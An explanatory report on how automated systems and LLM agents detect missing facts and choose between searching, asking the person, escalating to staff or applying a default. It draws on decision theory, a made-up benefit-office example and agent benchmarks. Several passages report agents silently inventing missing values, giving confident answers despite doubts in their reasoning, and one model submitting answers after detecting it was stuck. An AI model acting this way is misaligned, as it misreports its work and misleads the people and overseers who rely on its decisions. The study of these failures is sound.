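# Escalation and handoff from AI systems to staff when a needed fact is missing

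## What it means to know the factor but not its value

Escalation is an automated system's decision to send a question or a whole case to someone who works for the organization that runs it. Handoff is the transfer that follows, including what that person receives and what authority they have to decide. Benefit offices, airline help desks and robotaxi companies rely on both, sometimes because of suspected fraud or a case outside the rules. A more ordinary reason is that the system has identified which fact the decision depends on but does not have that fact.

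"The system" here means any automated decision-maker, whether a set of written rules, a classifier (a program that sorts cases by patterns learned from past ones), or an agent built on a large language model, which can converse, search databases and take actions. "Staff" are the organization's people who receive cases from the system. The "respondent" is whoever holds the fact, such as an applicant, a customer or a manager.

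The rules for Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, cover cases where officials know that earnings matter but don't know the amount. Each month's award depends on that month's earnings. Under regulation 61 of *The Universal Credit Regulations 2013*, officials take an employee's earnings from the reports that employers send to the tax authority, HMRC. If no report arrives, they count earnings as nil. But if they think the report is missing because of a failure to report, including a computer failure, they may instead settle the amount on whatever evidence they think fit.

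### The definition

A missing value is a fact on which, as the decider knows, the decision depends, and whose value the decider does not have.

Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, give two reasons why organizations process information. The first is uncertainty, in the narrow sense that managers know the variable but not its value. In a game of twenty questions, for example, each reply makes the hidden object easier to identify. The second is equivocality, where managers do not know whether the variable exists and so cannot ask about it.

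Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, a test of whether language models can pick the right clarifying question, give the idea a formal shape. A problem consists of variables, the range of values each can take, a set of constraints *C* that link them, the assignments *A* (the values already given) and a target *y*. It is underspecified if and only if the constraints and assignments together leave the target unknown:

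*C* ∧ *A* ⇒ ¬Known(*y*)

In a simple arithmetic problem, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and a child must work out how many she has now. The constraint is *y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁, where *y* is the number she has now, *x*₀ is the number she started with, and *x*₁ is the number she ate. The assignment is *x*₁ = 1, and *x*₀ is unknown. A set of variables is sufficient if knowing all of them would make *y* known, and an efficient questioner asks for the smallest sufficient set, which here is just *x*₀. In a benefit claim, *y* is "eligible" or "not eligible", the constraint is the income limit, and *x*₀ is last month's income. A value also counts as known if the system can derive it, as it can when the file holds a yearly total and all but one of the monthly figures.

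An unknown value therefore counts as missing here only if learning it would change the decision, so an empty box on a form is not enough. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents 43 planning tasks in which a person, or a program imitating one, holds facts that the agent's records lack. An optimization solver works out which of those facts change the best plan. In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles. Vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00 today, not 11:40 as the records show, and this changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but does not change the best plan. In a sweet-making task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best available profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend the same, whereas the true price of maltose changes the blend. Only the maltose price counts as a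 missing value, because an agent that learned the glucose price could not avoid the lower profit by choosing a different blend.

A decision can also come to depend on a factor as other facts arrive. In the ride-planning task, a 25-minute limit on each ride makes no difference to an agent that knows only the records, but it does matter when the day's other facts hold. An office that listed the necessary facts only once, at the design stage, could miss a case like that. The value of information is a separate calculation of how much loss the decider can expect to avoid by learning a factor's value before deciding.

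All this requires a system to identify what is missing, beyond sensing that something is. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reports tests in which language models often failed to pick the variables that would settle a problem, even when they were told how many were missing.

### Four things that resemble a missing value

An office's rules may omit a relevant factor altogether, such as whether a claimant supports a relative abroad. Then no field on the form is empty and no search comes back blank, so nothing prompts a question. Daft and Lengel call this equivocality, and the tasks that Tang and colleagues built include both this problem and missing values. Of their hidden facts, 48% change a number in the planning problem, but 25% add a constraint. An agent that has never considered ride limits has to think of them before it can ask what the limit is. The benchmark also rules out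 the usual remedy, an open question such as "any other constraints?", because the person answers only questions about a specific object. This keeps an agent from collecting every fact with one question, but a caseworker on the telephone would rightly ask an open question.

An ambiguous instruction is a different problem from a missing value. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline customer who asks for a "later" flight. The agent looks up the reservation and the available flights but never settles what "later" means, and it books the wrong flight. *QuestBench* places the two problems at different stages. Ambiguity arises while the solver is turning words into variables, and each reading gives a problem that can be solved. A missing value leaves one clear problem that can't be solved. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues,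 2025), a collection of questions that a model should decline to answer outright, also separates underspecified intent from underspecified context. In one of its examples, a dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and her owner asks how much to give her. The wording is clear, but the dog's weight is missing. I suspect people confuse the two problems because the remedy is often to ask the same person the same question.

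A classifier can also be unsure with every field filled in. It may give a claim a 55% chance of being eligible when no record or person holds further information that would change the figure. Statisticians divide this kind of doubt into aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the cases themselves, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little training data. Neither is a reason to write to the claimant. A hard case and an incomplete one can both get a low confidence score, so a single score doesn't distinguish them. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore has the agent report two numbers at each step, one for how far the request leaves details open and one for how confident the agent is in the action it proposes. The meanings of "aleatoric" and "epistemic" vary across this literature. Li, Zhang and colleagues use "aleatoric" for doubt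 about what the user wants and "epistemic" for facts to check in the world, and they say that these are working labels.

The last confusion comes from the word "value", which can also mean a priority. Two officials with the same complete file may disagree over whether a hardship fund should give priority to families or to people in rent arrears. Daft and Lengel describe managers from engineering, marketing and production who disagree about a company's goals, and say that "no outside data will resolve this issue". Such a case may well need to go to staff, but to someone with the authority to set policy, because requesting more information would only postpone the argument.

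### Where the value is, and who holds it

Some missing values already exist, whether in a record, in somebody's head, or out in the world where nobody has looked yet. An example of the last kind is the signals on a school bus in Austin. According to the NTSB, the US transport safety board, a robotaxi sent its remote staff a question about them in January 2026.

Where a factor's value can be found varies from person to person. DWP, the department that runs Universal Credit, explains in *Real Time Information* that the payroll feed leaves out self-employed income, which claimants must report themselves. The system can therefore usually find an employee's earnings for last month in a record, but it would need a self-employed plumber to report theirs. Often the system cannot tell in advance where the value is. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent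 that handles a purchase and doesn't have the longest acceptable delivery time. Earlier orders may or may not contain it, so if a search fails, either the figure is not there or the agent missed it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tried to count how often each source is the right one. They took 19,022 uncertain steps from a benchmark in which agents serve simulated shop and airline customers, had a language model label them, and corrected the labels by hand. Records, tools, policy or calculation could resolve 89.1% of the steps, and only the customer could resolve the other 10.9%. The 89.1% is too high for this question because it includes steps where the agent needed to check its own arithmetic, its search terms or whether it had finished the job. Without those steps, the customer's share rises to about 15%. It would probably be higher still in an office whose records are less complete than a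 benchmark's database.

Other values cannot be measured yet. In the middle of March, nobody knows a claimant's income for March or whether her new job will last until summer. Searching harder or sending a letter does not help, and neither does escalation, because staff would also have to guess. The system can usefully record the date, if there is one, when the value can first be measured.

When the missing value exists, the system usually has the request, the records and the rules, while the respondent knows their own circumstances, including any changes since the last entry in the file. Staff have authority, discretion and experience of similar cases, but they seldom know the value. Research on language-model agents tends to treat the respondent and staff as one person. In the purchasing example, the manager both knows the acceptable delivery time and has the power to set it, so asking the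 manager both requests information and escalates the case. In a benefit office these are separate acts, and a caseworker who receives a claim with no income figure may have to write to the claimant for it.

### The possible moves

Wang and colleagues let an agent do three things about a gap: search, ask, or carry on with work that does not depend on the answer. People do more than that. Lipshitz and Strauss, in *How decision-makers cope with uncertainty*, analysed 112 first-hand accounts of decisions and found five strategies: reducing the uncertainty, reasoning from assumptions, weighing the pros and cons of the options, forestalling, and suppressing the uncertainty. An automated system suppresses uncertainty whenever it fills a gap with a plausible figure and tells nobody. The legitimate moves, with an example of each from a benefit office, are these:

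- Search (retrieval): the system looks for last month's pay in the payroll database.
- Ask the respondent (a request for information): the system writes to the claimant for last month's payslip.
- Escalate to staff: the system sends the file to a caseworker, who decides on the other evidence in it.
- Take a reversible step, or wait: the office pays a small advance that it can recover later, or holds the claim until the next payroll report.
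- Decide on a default, the decision that takes effect if the value never arrives: the system treats income as nil.

These moves can be combined. In the model proposed by Wang and colleagues, an agent can keep searching after it has sent its question, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. It can also do other work while it waits, such as comparing suppliers' prices while the delivery time is still unknown. Regulation 61 combines four of the moves: the payroll feed is the search, claimants must supply information when officials require it, nil earnings are the default, and officials can override that default based on other evidence.

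A deferral rule determines which cases the system decides and which go to staff. The share of cases the system decides is called its coverage, and research on such rules is called learning to defer.

### A running example

The office in this example and all its figures are invented. The office decides claims for hardship payments, and eligibility depends on the claimant's income last month.

| Item | Figure |
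|---|---|
| Claims each week | 1,000 |
| Claims that lack last month's income | 120 |
| Share of those 120 that are in truth eligible | 70% |
| Cost of a wrong refusal | £500 |
| Cost of a wrong payment | £300 |
| Record search | £1; succeeds half the time |
| Letter to the claimant | £6, delay included; 80% reply |
| Staff review | £25; wrong in 10% of cases, in either direction |

A successful search or reply produces the income figure, which the example assumes is correct. Wang and colleagues make the same assumption about searches and answers in their model. It would be less safe with real payroll data, since employers sometimes report payments wrongly, and regulation 61 has a separate exception for those cases. A staff review produces a decision but no income figure. Caseworkers judge from the rest of the file, and they refuse one in ten of the eligible claimants they see and pay one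 in ten of the ineligible ones. The 70% would be the hardest figure for a real office to get, because someone would have to find out the truth about a sample of these claims.

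## Noticing and recording that a value is missing

The hardship office knows that 120 of its weekly claims lack last month's income because its form has a field for that figure and the system checks the field. Nobody would look for the figure if the form had no field for it, and if the system didn't check the field, a claim could reach a decision with it blank or, worse, with a zero in it.

### A list of required inputs

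The simplest way to notice a missing value is to list every value a decision needs and check each case against the list before deciding. Each entry should include the rules for the value as well as its name. For last month's income, the entry would specify that every claim needs the figure, that it may come from the payroll database or a payslip, that it must cover the calendar month before the claim, and that only a caseworker may enter an estimate. The system can then reject a payslip for an earlier month. Some entries also need a condition, such as requiring an employer's reference number for employees but not for self-employed people.

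Each decision needs its own list of required facts, even where one form serves several decisions. The office needs bank details to pay a claimant but not to decide whether she is eligible, so a claim without them shouldn't wait at the eligibility stage.

### Codes for the gap

A field can be blank for several reasons, and the right next step depends on the reason. The office therefore needs two fields for each required input, one for the value and one for its status.

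| Code | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Not asked | Nobody has searched for the income figure or written to the claimant | Search, then ask |
| Asked, no reply | The office wrote on 3 March and has heard nothing | Remind the claimant, or use the default after the deadline |
| Not applicable | A self-employed claimant has no employer's reference number | None |
| Sources conflict | The payroll database has £640 and the payslip £910 | Find out which is right, or send both to staff |
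| Out of date | The latest payslip is two months old | Ask for the newer one |
| Estimated | A caseworker put income at about £700 from bank statements | Decide, and keep the estimate visible to reviewers |

Conflicting, outdated and estimated values are all recorded as figures. A system that stores only the figure will treat the caseworker's £700 as if an employer had reported it. Similarly, a zero alone in a Universal Credit file can't show whether the employee earned nothing or the employer failed to report.

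Researchers who test language models also have to record missing values. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) records refusals and connection errors separately from unreadable answers, so that a policy refusal does not count as garbled output. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of when coding agents call for outside help, uses a dash where a measure does not apply and a footnote where an outcome is unknown. In one comparison, two versions of an agent had 46 and 48 known successes, with ten unknown outcomes each, so the second version could be anywhere from 12 successes ahead to 8 behind. If the researchers had counted the unknowns as failures, they would have reported a lead of two and hidden that range.

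### When the system fills the blank silently

Suppose the office's system writes £0 wherever the income is missing. Zero is below any income limit, so the system finds all 120 claimants eligible, and it does so with complete certainty, because the rule leaves no room for doubt once it has a figure. In truth 36 of them are ineligible. The system has worked out

P(eligible | income = £0) = 1

when the office needed

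P(eligible | income unknown) = 0.7

The system is certain that the decision follows from the figure, which has no bearing on whether the figure is right. A deferral rule that sends low-confidence cases to staff would not catch these cases, because they would be among the system's most confident decisions.

Filling each gap with the average income of other claimants does the same damage but is harder to notice. The classifier ends up scoring an imaginary average person 120 times. The best-known case of harm from averaging is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against benefit recipients on the basis of averaged incomes. A language-model agent can cause the same problem by writing a plausible income into its summary of the claim. Its later steps will then treat that income as a fact from the file. A status code prevents this only if the system passes it to every later step along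 with the figure.

### When the gap is itself evidence

The cause of a gap may also be related to the missing value. If a server fault had wiped the income from 120 claims picked by chance, those values would be *missing completely at random*, and the claims would be eligible about as often as the others. Values are, confusingly, called *missing at random* when the chance of a gap depends only on what the file records, such as whether the claimant is self-employed. They are *missing not at random* when the chance of a gap still depends on the missing value after the office has allowed for everything on file. This would happen if, among otherwise similar claimants, those who earned more were slower to send their payslips.

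Some more invented figures for the hardship office show the difference:

| | Income on file | Of these, eligible | Income missing | Of these, eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 840 | 756 (90%) | 60 | 54 (90%) |
| Self-employed | 40 | 20 (50%) | 60 | 30 (50%) |
| All claims | 880 | 776 (88%) | 120 | 84 (70%) |

An office that assumes the incomplete claims resemble the complete ones will expect 88% of the 120 to be eligible, or about 106 people. The true number is 84. Because the file records who is self-employed, the office can correct the mistake by applying each group's rate separately: 0.9 × 60 + 0.5 × 60 = 84. If the form had never asked about self-employment, the same values would be missing not at random. No calculation on the complete files would expose the error, and the office would have to establish eligibility for a sample of the incomplete claims.

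An unanswered letter is hard to interpret. Some claimants don't reply because they have found work and no longer need the payment, and others because they are ill or have moved. A classifier trained on past claims may learn to associate silence with ineligibility. It could then be right on average and still refuse the people who are ill. That association also stops holding when the cause of the missing values changes, for example when a payroll failure produces blanks for ordinary employees. The missing-value code should therefore record the cause wherever the office knows it.

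### Why language-model agents miss gaps that a form would catch

A language-model agent usually starts from a written request, which has no required fields to stop an otherwise complete-looking claim when a value is missing. A message asking for a hardship payment makes sense without an income figure, and the model can assume a likely figure and continue.

Extra training in step-by-step reasoning seems to make this worse. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including mathematics and science problems with necessary facts removed. Models with the extra training declined to answer 24% less often, on average, than the same models without it, and they often made up the missing context. The researchers suspect that the rewards used in training favour a definite answer. An instruction describing when not to answer helped.

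The models' written reasoning often expressed doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to say so. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that small reasoning models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information, but kept going and declined to answer less reliably than human volunteers did. When the researchers rewarded models for stopping once they had determined whether anything was missing, performance on unanswerable questions rose by 14.7% on average. At least for these models, then, much of the failure happens after they have identified what is missing.

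The newest large models may invent much less. In September 2026 the analyst firm Signal65 reported that Claude Fable 5.1 made up answers to 0.7% of questions whose answers were not in a set of documents, compared with 7.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the firm's own test, and it is easier than working through a claim because the agent has a fixed set of documents to check against.

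An agent that knows something is missing must still work out what it is. In *QuestBench*, Li and colleagues found that the best models of early 2025 picked the right question from a list on more than 90% of school arithmetic problems but on no more than half of the logic and planning problems. A model's score on the logic problems hardly changed when the researchers kept only those whose complete versions it could solve, so being able to solve a problem was not enough to pick the right question.

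Later tests made the task harder. *MIRA-Math* (2026) requires the model to word its own request precisely enough to identify the one missing value, and *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* withholds several values at once. In logic problems with two missing values, models underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it, and across the tests they often stopped asking too early. They answered the logic problems correctly once they had all the values, so their reasoning was not at fault. The same paper reports that one mid-sized model got 60–70% of cases right on an existing medical benchmark from the incomplete information alone. An office that judged an agent only by its final answers would count those guesses as successes.

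### HiL-Bench: gaps that appear during the work

These tests show the model the whole problem at the start, but in real work people find many gaps only after they have started. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues built a test around this for Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, and published it in April 2026 in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* They took 150 software-engineering tasks and 150 database tasks that leading models could mostly solve, and planted three to five gaps, or "blockers", in each.

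Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions, so only the first group are missing values in the strict sense. One task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The answer to each blocker must be impossible to look up or guess, which rules out values that an experienced programmer would assume. As a check, reference models had to fail at least 95% of the time without help.

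The agent has a tool called `ask_human`, which uses a second language model to compare the agent's question with the list of planted blockers. If the question targets one of them, the agent gets the answer. Otherwise it gets the reply "irrelevant question". In the hardship office, this tool would correspond to a person who always replies immediately and correctly.

The main score, Ask-F1, combines two fractions:

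Precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked

Recall = blockers resolved ÷ all blockers in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. In the paper's example, an agent facing five blockers asks 50 questions and resolves four of the blockers. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%.

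The results below show how often an agent solved a task in at least one of three attempts, first with all the missing information supplied and then with only the tool.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, with tool | Database Ask-F1 | Coding, full information | Coding, with tool | Coding Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
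| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

These figures come from the paper's main results table. The paper's text gives slightly different best results, 38% for database tasks and 12% for coding, and its headline range of 4–24% combines the two kinds of task.

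The drop is large, but the scoring accounts for part of it, because an agent must resolve every blocker to solve a task. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers in database tasks. An agent that resolved each blocker with that probability, independently, would resolve all four in a typical task only 14% of the time. In an office, a claim may lack only one value, so recall, the share of blockers resolved, is more useful than the share of tasks solved. Recall is still poor. On coding tasks, none of these four models resolved more than 37% of the blockers.

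Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failures, with people checking samples, and describe three patterns:

- GPT models rarely detected a gap and worked confidently from wrong beliefs. In one run, GPT-5.4 relied on a database column that its own instructions described as nonexistent.
- Claude Opus 4.6 often detected that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. This accounted for 45% of one class of its failures on database tasks, though that class had only 20 cases.
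- Gemini 3.1 Pro asked broadly and imprecisely on database tasks. It put 6.6 questions per task, and about a third of them were relevant.

The researchers also trained a smaller open model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that hit a blocker, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a bonus at the end for the share of blockers it had found. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all rose on tasks held back from training. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on coding tasks, and vice versa. The researchers conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it cannot resolve. That may be right, but each test set had just 30 tasks, and the scoring encourages asking. Even without the bonus, asking raises the expected score whenever a question has more than a one in four chance of being relevant.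 Every task in the benchmark contains gaps, so the results can't show how often such a model would ask someone a question when nothing is missing.

The four models in the table date from early 2026. An extended results table in the same paper adds GPT-5.5, which solved 29% of all tasks with an Ask-F1 of 53%, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 24% with an Ask-F1 of 44%. By June, Claude Opus 4.7 led the leaderboard for Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 27.7%, although its margin of error overlapped with those of the next three models. No scores seem to be public for models released since May 2026.

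The software around a model, called its harness, can greatly change the result. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Dynamics*, ran the tasks in commercial coding tools. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 7% of the tasks with its default settings and 53% when instructed that it must ask or fail. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, improved only from 3% to 15% with its best instructions. Claude Code responded more to a ban on inferring answers from existing code, which did little for Codex. *AM-Bench* (2026), with 20,160 runs of five models in four harnesses, also found that the rate of asking varied more between harnesses than between models. An organization that changes its agent's software or instructions should therefore remeasure how often the agent notices gaps, even if the model stays the same.

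### Fixed lists and learned detection

When the rules are already written out, a plain search through them finds missing values better than the language models tested in *QuestBench*. Li and colleagues used a search that works backwards from the target, up to ten steps deep, and it found a right question in 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems, where the best models managed about half. A required-inputs list has the same strength. It catches a missing payslip as reliably in the thousandth claim as in the first, and an auditor can see exactly what it checks.

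But the list covers only what its writers thought of, and it will accept a zero that an earlier program wrote into the income field. It also does badly with values that start to matter halfway through a case, and HiL-Bench suggests how common such gaps can be. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read a database task and ask questions but not look at the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. A form filled in at the start of such a case would presumably miss much the same gaps.

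Learned detection can catch an undefined phrase like "quick pit stops" that no list would contain. But nobody can predict which gaps it will miss, and a change of instructions can change its detection rate severalfold. *When and What to Ask* (2026) criticizes scripted sets of questions as brittle and hard to transfer to new kinds of tasks, but its own method trains models against itemized checklists, so somebody still has to write down what a good question would cover.

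In an office with settled rules, the list of required values should be checked first, and a blank item should be able to stop a decision. The agent can then read the rest of the file and add other gaps, but it should not be able to clear a gap without naming the source of the value. This requirement is meant to stop agents from mentioning a gap in their reasoning and then answering anyway. If agents keep reporting the same unlisted gap, staff can add it to the list. Over the years, the list will also collect items that rarely change a decision, and each will require a search or a letter whenever it is blank.

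## Working out whether the missing value is worth finding

The hardship office's system can't decide a claim when a required input is missing. The office must then choose whether to find the value. Finding it takes money and time, and on some claims no possible value could change the decision.

### A quick test

The system can begin by trying every plausible value to see whether the decision changes. If it never changes, the office should decide without asking. In the claim where the payroll database has £640 and the payslip £910, both figures would be under an income limit of £1,000 a month. The claimant would be eligible either way, so nobody would need to find out which figure is right. If the limit were £800, somebody would need to find out, because the claimant would be under the limit on one figure and over it on the other.

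*Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) gives the general argument. Suppose one option has the lowest expected cost whatever the result of a test. The decider would choose that option with or without the test, and its expected cost before the test equals its average expected cost afterwards. The test therefore does not reduce expected cost, so any cost of running it is a net loss.

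It is hard to decide which incomes are plausible. If the system allows any income from nothing to £3,000, it will ask about almost everyone. If it assumes that last month's income was within £50 of the month before, it will ask about very few people and miss those who have just lost or started a job. An office can set the range using how much incomes changed from month to month in past claims. Even then, the test gives a value just inside the range the same weight as one in the middle, and the office needs probabilities to weight them differently.

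### The expected value of perfect information

The expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, is the average loss a decider would avoid by learning the truth before choosing. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, set out the idea in "Information Value Theory" (1966), which Howard and Matheson (1984) include in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer had covered the same ground in a 1961 textbook. In terms of losses, the formula is:

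EVPI = minₐ Σ *p*(ω) *L*(*a*, ω) − Σ *p*(ω) minₐ *L*(*a*, ω)

Here ω is the true state, *p*(ω) is its probability, *a* is a decision and *L*(*a*, ω) is the loss from making that decision in that state. The expression to the left of the minus sign is the expected loss when the office has to pick one decision without knowing the state. The expression to the right is the expected loss when it learns the state first and picks the best decision for it.

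In the hardship office the income figure settles whether a claimant is eligible, and a correct decision loses nothing, so the right-hand part is zero. The left-hand part is the smaller of two expected losses for each of the 120 incomplete claims:

Pay by default: 0.3 × £300 = £90

Refuse by default: 0.7 × £500 = £350

Paying is the better default, and the income figure is worth at most £90 a claim.

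The better default depends on the chance, *p*, that the claimant is eligible. On average, paying loses (1 − *p*) × £300 and refusing loses *p* × £500. These are equal when 300 − 300*p* = 500*p*, or *p* = 37.5%. The office should pay if the chance is higher than that and refuse if it is lower. The threshold is under one half because a wrong refusal costs more than a wrong payment.

| Chance the claimant is eligible | Better default | Most the income figure can be worth |
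|---|---|---|
| 1% | Refuse | £5 |
| 20% | Refuse | £100 |
| 37.5% | Either | £187.50 |
| 50% | Pay | £150 |
| 70% | Pay | £90 |
| 90% | Pay | £30 |
| 99% | Pay | £3 |

The office is most uncertain about a claim when the chance of eligibility is 50%, but finding the missing figure is most useful when the chance is 37.5%, where the two defaults are equally good. Sending letters for the most uncertain claims would therefore miss some of the claims where the figure is most useful.

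Among the 120 incomplete claims, 90% of the employees and 50% of the self-employed are eligible. The income figure is worth £30 for an employee and £150 for a self-employed claimant, and the £90 is the average of the two. If the office can't write to everyone, it should write to the self-employed first.

All these sums assume that the office uses the better default. If its rules made it refuse every incomplete claim, it would lose £350 a claim, and finding the income would be worth up to £350. Finding the income is worth less when the office can undo a mistake. If it could recover half of each wrong payment at no cost, the loss from each one would fall to £150, and finding the income would be worth only £45.

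### What a search or a letter is worth

Neither a search nor a letter always produces the figure, so each is worth its chance of success times £90, less its own cost:

Search: 0.5 × £90 − £1 = £44

Letter: 0.8 × £90 − £6 = £66

The office can't add these together to get £110, because a letter adds nothing after a successful search, and no combination can be worth more than £90. A staff review needs a separate calculation because it costs £25 and produces a decision that may be wrong.

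*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) uses the same comparison to work out when a patent examiner should stop reading search results. The examiner reads another document only if its chance of being relevant, times the EVPI, exceeds the cost of reading it. For the hardship office, a letter is worthwhile when 0.8 × EVPI is more than £6, which means the EVPI must be more than £7.50. That holds for any claimant whose chance of being eligible is between 1.5% and 97.5%. Because a letter costs so little, the office needs only a rough estimate of that chance.

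These sums are also based on the chance of eligibility staying at 70% after a failed search or an unanswered letter. If only 30% of the people who don't reply are eligible, the office would do better to refuse them, at an expected loss of 0.3 × £500 = £150 each. They make up a fifth of the people it writes to, so £30 of the original £90 loss remains, and the letter is worth £60 before its cost instead of £72.

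An unreliable answer can be worth far less than the truth. Howard and Matheson work through an invented case of a regulator that must ban, restrict or permit a chemical that may cause cancer. With no further information, the best choice is to restrict it, at an expected cost of $2.2 million. Knowing for certain how many people are exposed to the chemical, and how heavily, would save $0.4 million. A fallible test of exposure would save nothing, because the regulator would restrict the chemical whatever the result.

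### Several missing values at once

The chemical example also shows why an office can't value each missing fact separately and add up the results.

| What the regulator learns | How carcinogenic the chemical is | How much people are exposed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | $1.10 million | $0.40 million | $1.38 million |
| The result of a fallible test | $0.24 million | $0 | $0.46 million |

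Knowing both the chemical's true exposure and its true carcinogenicity is worth less than the sum of their separate values, because either fact alone prevents some of the same mistakes. The two fallible tests are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, because the regulator would still restrict the chemical after an exposure result or a middling carcinogenicity result alone, but not after some pairs of results.

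The hardship office would have the same problem if it also set a limit on savings. Suppose a claim lacks both the income and savings figures, and the claimant has a 35% chance of meeting each limit, independently of the other. Her chance of meeting both is 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12%, so the office refuses by default. Learning that she met either limit would raise her chance to 35%, which is still below the 37.5% threshold, so the office would refuse her anyway. Finding just one figure is therefore worth nothing, but finding both is worth 0.1225 × £500, or about £61.

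A system that judges the worth of each question separately would ask neither. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* acknowledges this weakness in its own rule, which considers only the next test. The office can reduce the problem by running the quick test on pairs of missing values before it drops either one.

### Whether people and agents ask this way

People ask questions roughly as the formula predicts. In *Act or Clarify*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) predicted that people would ask more when they were unsure and when a mistake would cost more. They measured both together as expected regret, which is the same quantity as EVPI. In one experiment, 125 people played someone answering a question, such as a bartender whose customer asks what drinks there are. Being unsure what the customer wanted made them ask more often when the menu was long, but not when it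 was short enough to recite.

In another experiment, about 120 people rated how likely they were to act on an instruction or to ask about it first. Adding a second possible meaning, such as a second kitchen cabinet that might hold the pots, raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100. A third cabinet made no further difference. Making the possible mistake more serious, from opening the wrong cabinet to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, added only about 4 points. The researchers call this a rational trade-off, but people responded far more to whether there was doubt than to how much there was or how serious a mistake would be. Caseworkers who rely on their sense of when to ask might therefore choose poorly which of two doubtful claims deserves the letter. The stakes in the experiment were imagined, though, and people might react more strongly to real ones.

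Software can calculate whether a question is worth asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called REVOIR for agents that receive vague requests. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. For each candidate question, REVOIR simulates the reply under each meaning, revises the weights, and estimates how much the answer would improve the agent's next action. The agent asks the best question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts at once.

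The researchers compared REVOIR with methods that ask whichever question reduces uncertainty most. On ambiguous factual questions, with the model GPT-5.4-mini, those methods gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The hardship office example shows why. A claimant's exact income removes more uncertainty than a yes or no to "Was it under £1,000?", but it is no more useful for a decision that depends only on the limit.

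REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, on a set of cooking tasks. A model trained specially for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an agent that always asked, by about 6 percentage points, so some of its advantage must come from how it uses the answers. Ordinary reasoning models asked less as the researchers raised their reasoning effort. All the users in these tests were simulated, and the agents mostly lacked information about what the user meant or liked. Nobody has yet shown that the same estimates work for a fact such as last month's income.

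### Minimax regret, for when there are no probabilities

An office that has just added an item to its list may not know how often each value occurs. It can still compare decisions by regret, the gap between the result of a decision and the best result possible in the same circumstances. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) defines the method for a system that doesn't know its user's preferences. The system finds the largest regret that each decision could lead to and picks the decision for which it is smallest, called the minimax-regret decision.

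The hardship office's maximum regret is £300 if it pays, which occurs if the claimant turns out to be ineligible, and £500 if it refuses. Paying is therefore the minimax regret choice, and the office doesn't need the 70% figure to work that out.

The method would give the same answer if only 1% of the claimants were eligible, even though paying would then lose an average of £297 a claim and refusing £5. Ignoring probabilities is a serious fault when the office has even rough ones. It is more defensible for one-off plans, where past cases are little help in judging whether a vehicle has to be back early today.

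Tang and colleagues apply minimax regret to such plans in Ask2Decide, the benchmark of 43 planning tasks that includes the door-to-door rides and the sweet-making. They score each plan by its loss. The best plan scores 0, a plan that nobody could carry out scores 1, and any other plan scores the fraction by which it falls short of the best, up to 1. The regret of not knowing a hidden fact *h* is:

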